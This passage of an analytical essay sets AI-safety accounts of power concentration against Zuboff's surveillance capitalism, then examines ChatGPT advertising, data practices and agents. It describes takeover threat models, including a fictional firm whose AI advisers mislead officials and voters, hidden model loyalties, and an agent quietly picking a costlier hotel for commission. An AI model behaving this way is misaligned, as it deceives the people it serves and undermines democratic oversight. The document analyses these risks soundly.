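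80,000 Hours uses a story about a fictional company, Apex AI, to show how the routes could combine. In 2029 Apex's models learn to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster, and voters who ask their own AI assistants are told that the merger serves the national interest. The president drops the proposal. By 2035 Apex's executives could take control openly but have no need to.

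This is close to Zuboff's fourth stage, in which firms use their control of essential infrastructure to set terms for governments. But Apex gains this power by automating work and advising officials, and it could do both without behavioural surplus.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Most people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people tend to overlook it because they have never lived without it.

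In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output goes to workers. Companies grow coffee and build houses for ordinary people because they have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would produce what those owners wanted. Competition would push firms to hand work to AI whatever their managers preferred, because a firm that required human approval for each decision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so employers would need the AI even sooner.

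People might live comfortably on dividends or public payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

Their argument about states draws on the historian Charles Tilly. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI officials would have fewer such reasons. Oil is a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil money and give their citizens little political say. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently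 outlast some of the pressures that helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a state that needed almost nobody.

Democracies also look after pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. This is a fair objection to the idea that states serve only those who are useful to them. But votes decide who governs because officials and soldiers accept the result, and automation would reduce the number of people whose acceptance is needed.

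Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Until now an ideology has needed living believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it ruined the people who believed it.

People who noticed any of this would presumably try to stop it, but the systems they would use are changing too, Kulveit and colleagues argue. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but the companies replacing them could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on winning over public opinion.

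### Where personal data comes in

Zuboff's sequence begins with data collection. The safety accounts begin with automation, and most of their steps would work without records about individuals.

| Route | Main source of power | Closest part of Zuboff's sequence | Need for personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Replacing soldiers and officials | None | Not needed to replace them; useful for finding opponents |
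| Hidden loyalties | Control over how models are trained | Concentration of computational knowledge | None |
| Exclusive access | Models that nobody else can use | Concentration of computational knowledge | Little, except for tailored persuasion |
| Economic forces | Income from automated work | Systemic dominance | None |
| Epistemic interference | Control over information and advice | Epistemic inequality; remote actuation of behaviour | Needed to tailor messages to individuals, but not for secrecy or generally biased advice |
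| Gradual disempowerment | Competition to replace people | Systemic dominance, without a firm directing it | Not needed in the economy; useful for AI companions and personalised culture |

On these accounts, personal data is more useful for keeping power than for gaining it. A ban on data extraction, Zuboff's central remedy, would therefore leave most of these routes to power open. It would do more against a regime that had already taken power. A ruler with loyal robots could suppress a protest, but he would still need to know who was organising the next one, and personal data would help him find out.

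The accounts also differ on what the powerful need from everyone else. A surveillance capitalist needs people to keep clicking and buying, so people have some leverage if they can act together. In the safety account, a ruler or company that had automated everything could ignore a boycott. The safety account is therefore bleaker, but it describes a world that doesn't yet exist.

### What developers say about their own power

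Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that even autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei then ranks the actors he fears, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including the companies is awkward for him. They control the models and the data centres, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to "brainwash". He thinks they mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance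 is enough to control them, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda.

The ranking suits Anthropic's business, since Amodei concludes that the United States should deny China advanced chips and that Anthropic should supply American defence and intelligence agencies. Quartz called the essay a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Forethought instead warns that the danger of a coup is greatest in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States. It counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage one, along with heads of state and military officials.

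Amodei has said similar things in interviews. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju* reports that the American television programme 60 Minutes asked him who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and he answered that nobody had. Fortune (2026) reported that he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had come about "almost by accident". Chance may explain why he in particular runs one of these companies, but the small number of them has a lot to do with the cost of compute.

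The question of who should hold power became a public dispute in November 2026, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei thought people would, and should, safely hand some authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control (summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*). Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control. A few days earlier, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be a terrible sales pitch.

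Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". His critics could point to earlier remarks that The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* collected. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order people around. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark is a prediction and not a wish. He could defend the second with the distinction in his post between AI that performs a task, such as driving a car, and AI that governs people.

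That distinction is clear for a car but much less so for a government office. An official who decides whether a family gets housing benefit is performing a task. If AI takes over ten thousand such tasks, the government loses ten thousand people who could have refused an unjust instruction, even though nobody voted to be governed by AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect power to pass to AI in roughly this way. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei also said that Anthropic automates tasks in much the same way as its rivals, and he dismissed their talk of human agency as positioning. He is right that the companies' products differ less than their statements about control.

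### How much depends on rapid automation

Many critics consider these futures too speculative to guide policy. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in an AI system, and that people had devised every major advance in how models are built. He also said that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The exam figures are weak evidence of a slowdown, because scores already close to the maximum can't rise much.

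Some of his evidence is also out of date. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the company told investors each version of the model directly speeds up work on the next. This is the kind of feedback loop the safety accounts describe. It doesn't yet show that a developer can pull far ahead of its rivals, because writing code is only part of research and the other developers use AI in the same way.

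Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The executives who expect such systems within a few years know the technology well, but they also have to attract investors.

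Robots are further behind than software. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. 80,000 Hours also points out that would-be dictators would be less willing to use an AI system in a coup if they feared it might turn on them.

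The routes depend on speed to different extents. A company can outgrow the world only if it gets far ahead and stays there. A military coup requires reliable combat robots, but perhaps only in a few units. Gradual disempowerment could happen over decades with several competing developers, because each employer just needs to find AI cheaper than staff. Evidence of slow progress is therefore a good argument against a company outgrowing the world but a poor one against gradual disempowerment, although slow progress would give voters and legislators longer to respond.

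### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some critics think the safety argument itself does harm. El Louadi quotes Whittaker as saying that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power, so nobody needs to imagine a future AI that kills everyone. El Louadi himself argues that talk of extinction diverts money and attention to problems that nobody can yet study, lets the biggest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and makes the public accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the drive to build human-level AI grew out of utopian ideas rooted in eugenics, and that its backers use the language of safety to evade accountability.

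The Wire Science made a related complaint, suggesting that people who profit from AI give up much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by repairing the damage they are already doing. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation from the opposite political direction in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that the company's leaders sincerely believe what they say. Even if they do, their warnings can still be good for business.

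The charge applies less well to concentrated power than to extinction. Forethought names chief executives of AI companies as likely coup leaders, which does not flatter them, and El Louadi himself classes power concentration as an observable harm. But the safety accounts flatter the product, because they assume these companies may soon be able to sell something that can replace an army. Doctorow accused critics of surveillance capitalism of believing advertisers' sales claims, and it is reasonable to suspect the safety accounts of believing those of AI companies.

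*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly tested part of the distraction charge. The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across the groups.

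People who read about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms. In February, their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The May experiment gave some support to the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June participants also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

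These experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming articles cause readers to forget about bias or job losses. They don't resolve the complaint about institutions, because a parliament with time for one AI bill this year, or a foundation with a fixed budget, may have to choose between concerns that a person can easily hold at once.

The experiments also took place before human extinction from AI became a widely discussed topic. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not mobilised the public for long, whereas messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).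 The effect of reading five headlines in a survey may not reliably predict the effect of weeks of such coverage.

A large expert study suggests that specialists don't see present and future risks as competing concerns. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The five risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. In a separate question, 23.5 percent put centralised power among their top three concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

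The experts who rated centralised power gave it, on average, an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 25 percent). With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to 11 percent, a reduction of about two fifths. The estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6 to 7 percent, a reduction of well over half. The experts evidently expected such measures to reduce the risk from centralised power less than the risk from competition.

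The 18 percent covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The risk category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and both a financial loss of more than $100 billion and the collapse of democracy around the world counted as catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

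The experts assigned most responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments. They considered infrastructure providers, which include the cloud companies, less responsible and among the least vulnerable. The AI Now Institute would probably object that this assigns too little responsibility to the owners of the chips.

### Present harms as the start of a catastrophe

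The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect the two kinds of concern by distinguishing decisive catastrophes, in which AI causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until they can no longer withstand a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms in her accumulative scenario as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

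Suppose that forged recordings have made voters doubt the news, and that layoffs have cut tax revenue and angered people. A cyberattack then disrupts the counting of votes in a close election. A trusted government could explain what had happened and hold the vote again, but half of this country's population believes that the government staged the attack. None of the earlier harms was a catastrophe, but together they made a repairable failure dangerous.

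If Kasirzadeh is right, work on today's harms is also work on existential risk, and much of the dispute over whether one distracts from the other disappears. Zuboff's concerns also fit her account better than they fit the others, because manipulation and surveillance often rely on personal data. But her account is harder to test than a prediction of a coup, because almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse.

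Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might stop the decline. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people threatened by new technology have often organised against it. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could produce upheaval before the AI arrives, although upheaval can also go badly.

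The alarm about AI in September 2026 gives his argument some support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers were asking governments and other outsiders to restrain the whole field because they saw no safe way to slow down alone. But a frightened public still needs a way to make companies and governments listen. Strikes, for example, work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink.

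## Do AI developers make their money from behavioural data?

People have some leverage over companies that need their money or data, so how much they have over AI developers depends on what those developers sell. To fit Zuboff's theory, a developer would have to collect surplus data, turn it into forecasts, sell the forecasts and eventually steer people's behaviour. Unlike Google and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic started without advertising, and in February 2026 they took opposite positions on it.

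### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* traces how the company changed its mind. At the end of that year OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $4 billion and expected to spend $5 billion more than it took in. By April 2025 its leaked forecasts included income from "free user monetization". A month later it hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed.

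OpenAI started showing ads to adults in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to its announcement *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for people on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans and business accounts have no ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries by late October.

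OpenAI says the ads pay for access for people who can't or won't subscribe. This is a serious argument, since more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week and every answer costs money. Without advertising, OpenAI would have to limit the free service more tightly or cover its cost with money from subscribers and investors.

### From a conversation to an advertisement

Someone who types "waterproof hiking boots" into a search engine tells advertisers which product they are interested in. A conversation is harder to match with an ad, because people change the subject and often never mention a product. OpenAI handles this with a separate language model it calls the orchestrator. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, the orchestrator summarises the conversation and assesses whether any ad would be useful to the user before it factors in what advertisers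 would pay.

The orchestrator also writes its own search queries. In an example from OpenAI's engineers, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The user never connects the two, but the orchestrator may search the stock of ads for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. Software then filters and scores the ads it finds, partly by predicting clicks and purchases, and the best ones enter an auction. Often no ad is suitable, so the user sees none.

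OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, but a simple version shows how such an auction works. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 a click and has a 1 percent chance of getting one, while another bids $3 and has a 2 percent chance. Their ads are worth 5 cents and 6 cents per showing, so the $3 bidder wins. It pays just enough to match its rival's 5 cents, which is $2.50 a click. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, advertisers have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them.

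As in Meta's auction, better forecasts bring in more money per showing. Zuboff's prediction step is clearly present.

The forecast can also be used after the conversation ends. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that someone who had talked about hiking in Yosemite might see an ad for discounted hiking shoes days later, while asking for help with a work email. In practice the matching has sometimes been much cruder. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* analysed traffic captured from consenting users and found that one account received six ads in six conversations, each related to the topic. A conversation about visiting the Great Wall produced an ad for Chinese food delivery. The study found no evidence either way on whether earlier conversations affected which ads appeared.

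### What OpenAI collects and what advertisers see

OpenAI can base every ad on the current conversation, the user's language and their general location. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads, according to its FAQ for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that personalisation is on unless the user switches it off. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

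Advertisers learn much less. They see totals such as views, clicks, spending and purchases, but no conversations, names or memories. They can describe the kinds of conversation where their product might be relevant, but they can't find out which conversations their ads appeared in. Vijaye Raji, an OpenAI executive, said advertisers should not expect reports on users' prompts or on the intentions OpenAI had inferred from them. Google gives advertisers a little more, since its reports on AI search include an approximation of what the user wanted.

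This secrecy protects users from advertisers but not from OpenAI. It also strengthens OpenAI's position, because advertisers who can't see users' intentions have to keep paying the company that can. Zuboff's epistemic inequality therefore applies to advertisers as well as users.

Advertisers also send a good deal of information to OpenAI. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced a pixel that shops can place on their websites to report purchases and sign-ups. The researcher who captured the traffic found that the code reported which products people viewed. The code kept a token from the ad click for 30 days, so OpenAI could connect what someone did in the shop with the ad they had clicked.

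Advertisers can also upload lists of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, then target those people, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much for them. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users for targeting, which prevents an advertiser from aiming at a single household or a small town. But a list of 100,000 recent mothers would be large enough, so the rule limits precise targeting more than it limits the use of sensitive categories. OpenAI has separate rules on how advertisers may use customer data.

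OpenAI also uses the older advertising networks. The Keyword reported that OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on April 30, 2026 to say that it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. OpenAI says it does this to promote its own products, and that it also tells the partners things like whether someone has signed up for free ChatGPT. It turns marketing cookies on by default for free users.

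OpenAI doesn't need any of this to answer questions. Data about a purchase from a shoe shop is behavioural surplus on any reading of Zuboff's definition. The collection also grew roughly as her extraction imperative would predict. In January OpenAI described ads chosen from the current conversation, in February it added past chats, and by the end of August it had the pixel and uploaded customer lists. OpenAI needed money from advertisers, who had asked for better measurement.

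### OpenAI's limits on its own advertising

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised never to sell users' data to advertisers, to keep answers independent of ads and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18. It bans political advertising and keeps ads away from conversations about politics or the user's own health. Its advertising policies define personal vulnerability to include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship.

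These limits exclude some of the most disturbing uses of chat records, including the kind of voter targeting that Zuboff describes, but enforcing them requires OpenAI to infer a lot about its users. It trains software to distinguish people discussing their own mental illness from people reading about the subject, and it guesses users' ages partly from when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. To avoid advertising to lonely teenagers, a company has to work out who might be one, so the promise mainly restricts how OpenAI uses what it knows about people.

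OpenAI's promise about time spent, if kept, distinguishes ChatGPT from a social media feed. But each conversation creates another place for an ad, so the company has a financial reason to want more conversations. The ad labels have also become less prominent. According to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, early ads came in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but by October the box was gone and the label had moved to the side.

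*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that outsiders can't easily check whether ads affect the answers. OpenAI says it runs ads and answers on separate systems. Even if that remains true, the company has begun to let advertisers supply conversation as well as pictures and slogans. In September it introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that answer questions using information the brand chooses (AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*). Users have to click on an ad to start one.

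### A small business with large forecasts

OpenAI announced on August 31 that ChatGPT advertising had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the rate was $2 billion in November and reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, November 30.

A run rate projects a full year's revenue from the pace of a recent period. A $3 billion run rate for one day means that OpenAI earned about $8.2 million that day, which was one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Friar cautioned her audience that she didn't want to "oversell it" and that the rate would take time to become steady, according to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

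If daily revenue grew evenly between the announced milestones, advertising would bring in about $850 million in 2026. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), so advertising would supply between 2 and 3 percent. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, advertising would bring in $3 billion a year, which is about 6 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion and less than Meta takes in over five days.

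The rest comes from subscriptions, business contracts and payments for API use. In March 2026 Friar put the split at about 60 percent from consumers and 40 percent from businesses (The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*). On these figures, OpenAI mainly sells software, and advertising is a small part of its business.

OpenAI expects advertising to become a much larger part of its business. In April it told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). In February it had reportedly forecast total revenue of $280 billion by 2030. If both forecasts came true, advertising would supply more than a third of its revenue. OpenAI will probably miss the 2026 figure by a wide margin, so the 2030 advertising forecast is better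 evidence of what it intends than of what it will earn.

Advertisers' results so far give another reason for doubt. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports a study by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze that compared paid visits to online shops from ChatGPT and Google Search. It found that 0.37 percent of visits from ChatGPT led to a purchase, compared with 1.17 percent from Google. US advertisers took in an average of $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT and $2.45 from Google. OpenAI suggests an initial maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At the study's average revenue per ChatGPT visit, a shop that paid even $1 a click would lose money unless its new customers came back.

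OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales were three times its spending on ads, but OpenAI chose that example. More than 100,000 advertisers had tried ChatGPT ads by late October, and New Street Research estimated that about 60,000 were active early that month, so many seem to have left. But problems with tracking may hide some sales. Financial companies, which can earn a lot from a single customer, also increased their share of US spending on ChatGPT ads from 2 to 13 percent between April and September.

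The weak sales suggest that more intimate data does not automatically make advertising better. ChatGPT may have information about a user's marriage, job and holiday plans, but a few words typed into Google are still a better sign that someone is about to buy shoes. OpenAI may close the gap by training its predictions on the purchase records it collects, which gives it a reason to collect them.

### Anthropic's promise to carry no ads

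Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising. It promised not to show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence Claude's answers, or add product placements users hadn't asked for.

*Claude is a space to think* mainly argues that advertising would change an AI assistant's incentives. If a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without advertising would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with advertising would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell something. Anthropic adds that many conversations are deeply personal, and that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model translate into behaviour. The company also argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude, and that advertising tends to spread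 once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

The growth of ChatGPT's advertising during 2026 supports that last point. OpenAI's best answer is that an ad-free service at this scale excludes people who can't pay. Anthropic accepts that its choice not to run ads has drawbacks and says it may offer cheaper plans.

Anthropic's promise to keep advertising out of Claude is also good marketing. The company mocked chatbot advertising in its Super Bowl commercials. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads had reached about 225,000 by mid-February, more than three times the January figure. Anthropic reserves the right to change its mind as long as it explains why, and OpenAI's Sam Altman went from calling advertising a "last resort" to a published advertising plan in less than two years.

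For now, Anthropic's income fits the promise, because it comes from business contracts and subscriptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*). A developer can evidently become one of the largest in the world without selling predictions about its users, which is the clearest counterexample to the view that AI is simply surveillance capitalism with new methods.

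### Chats as raw material at Meta and Google

Meta already had an advertising business. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting on December 16. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta excluded conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects. It also left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at first. Elsewhere, users could opt out only by not using the assistant.

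Meta's practice follows every step of Zuboff's sequence up to the sale. Meta answers a user's question about hiking trails, then uses the same words to improve a forecast that advertisers pay for. The assistant can be free and lose money on every answer, as long as it makes the ads on Instagram more valuable. The regional exceptions also support Zuboff's claim that governments could have prevented all this, since Meta could evidently offer the assistant without the practice where the law was stricter.

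Google began showing ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in the United States in 2024, and started testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search, in 2025. But Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in the separate Gemini app and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved to ads so early. Google could afford to wait because it was earning more than $80 billion a quarter from advertising elsewhere.

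### Training on conversations

King and colleagues reviewed the companies' policies and found that all four train on consumers' conversations by default. The companies differ in what else they do with those conversations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main revenue | Subscriptions and businesses | Businesses and subscriptions | Advertising | Advertising |
| Chats help choose ads | On the Free and Go plans | No | In AI search; no ads in the Gemini app as of January 2026 | Yes, with regional exceptions |
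| Trains on consumers' chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chatbot subscribers can be both customers and a source of training data. When Anthropic started training on chats unless users opted out, it included people with individual subscriptions as well as free users, and OpenAI also trains on individual subscribers' chats by default. The saying that people who don't pay for a product become the product is therefore too simple for chatbots.

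Businesses get better terms than individual users because AI developers typically don't train on a business's data unless it agrees. Developers make this concession to some of their largest customers, which suggests that conversations are not their most valuable asset. The concession makes sense if a developer earns more from a bank's subscription than it could from learning how the bank works, and if the bank would otherwise go elsewhere. Individual users could ask for the same terms but have less bargaining power.

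Jennifer King, the study's lead author, is more worried about companies with many products. If someone asks a chatbot for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, she says, the company might classify them as medically vulnerable, and they would then see ads for medicines across its other services. Companies could plausibly do this, but her example isn't evidence that any of the four has. OpenAI and Meta both say they keep health conversations out of their ad targeting, though they might not recognise a request for recipes as a health conversation, because the user never mentions being ill.

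### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that language models would create a market in people's plans. Companies in this intention economy would sell early signs of what someone means to do, such as booking a flight or voting for a candidate, whereas companies in the attention economy sell a chance to be seen. A conversational assistant is well placed to collect those signs because people explain their reasons to it and it can ask follow-up questions. Chaudhary and Penn also expect companies to influence plans while people are still forming them.

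The writer Doc Searls had used the same phrase in a 2012 book for something more hopeful. His version differs because customers control the information. They announce what they want on their own terms, and sellers compete to provide it.

Chaudhary and Penn wrote more than a year before ChatGPT carried ads, so they relied on companies' statements and research. Some of this evidence is weak. They quote OpenAI's 2023 request for data that "expresses human intention", but OpenAI meant long pieces of writing and conversations rather than disconnected snippets. Meta's Cicero, which inferred other players' plans and negotiated with them in the board game Diplomacy, is evidence that the technique was possible, but not that anyone would sell the results.

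OpenAI's ad system is much better evidence for Chaudhary and Penn's thesis. Its orchestrator infers an intention the user hasn't stated, and OpenAI then auctions the chance to respond to it. Samantha Jacobson, who manages OpenAI's advertising partnerships, expressed the same idea when she told an industry audience that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are trying to do.

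Search engines have sold access to people's intentions for twenty-five years, though, so the market isn't new. A chatbot can also infer an intention from an ordinary conversation and store it until a seller wants to act on it. The more alarming part of the thesis, that companies will shape the intentions they sell, remains a prediction. The low purchase rates suggest that the ads, at least, are not yet very good at shaping what people intend to buy.

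### Agents that read the mail

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, often with access to their email, calendar and accounts. In January 2026, Google introduced an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history. In February, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. Altman wrote that he expected such agents to "quickly become core to our product offerings" (MediaPost).

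Zuboff's idea of surplus is much harder to apply to agents. A weather app doesn't need your contacts, so collecting them is plainly excessive. An agent that rearranges your week might need your contacts, mail, location and bank balance, and nobody can say in advance which message will matter. Almost any data could be necessary for the service, so a rule against only unnecessary collection would forbid very little. A rule limiting how the data is used later would be more effective.

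Such rules also have to cover information after it passes from one service to another. In 2017, Google stopped using the contents of Gmail to personalise ads. It says that it doesn't train Gemini directly on people's inboxes either, but may train on their prompts and Gemini's answers after steps to remove personal details. Gemini's summary of an email is one of those answers, so it could be used for training after the same steps. OpenAI can use ChatGPT's personalised responses to help choose ads, which would seem to include answers that draw on someone's email, unless the subject is sensitive.

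How a developer earns money from an agent matters at least as much as what the agent can read. Suppose an agent is choosing between two similar hotel rooms. One costs $170 and earns the developer a 5 percent commission, or $8.50. The other costs $180 and earns it 15 percent, or $27. The developer makes $18.50 more if the agent picks the room that costs the user $10 more. The developer can do this without selling any data or showing an ad, and because the user left the choice to the agent, they may never see the cheaper room.

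OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the merchant a fee on each sale. OpenAI introduced it in September 2025 and shelved it about six months later, PYMNTS reports. Anthropic wants Claude to make purchases and bookings, and says that the user should always initiate them. That rules out unrequested offers, but a user who asks Claude to book a hotel still has to trust its choice.

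An agent paid only by subscription has no such conflict. It would know as much about its user as an agent paid by commission, but in Zuboff's terms it would reinvest the data in the service. Giving agents access to people's lives therefore leads to an intention economy only if sellers can pay to influence what the agents do.

### What the theory explains and what paid services leave over

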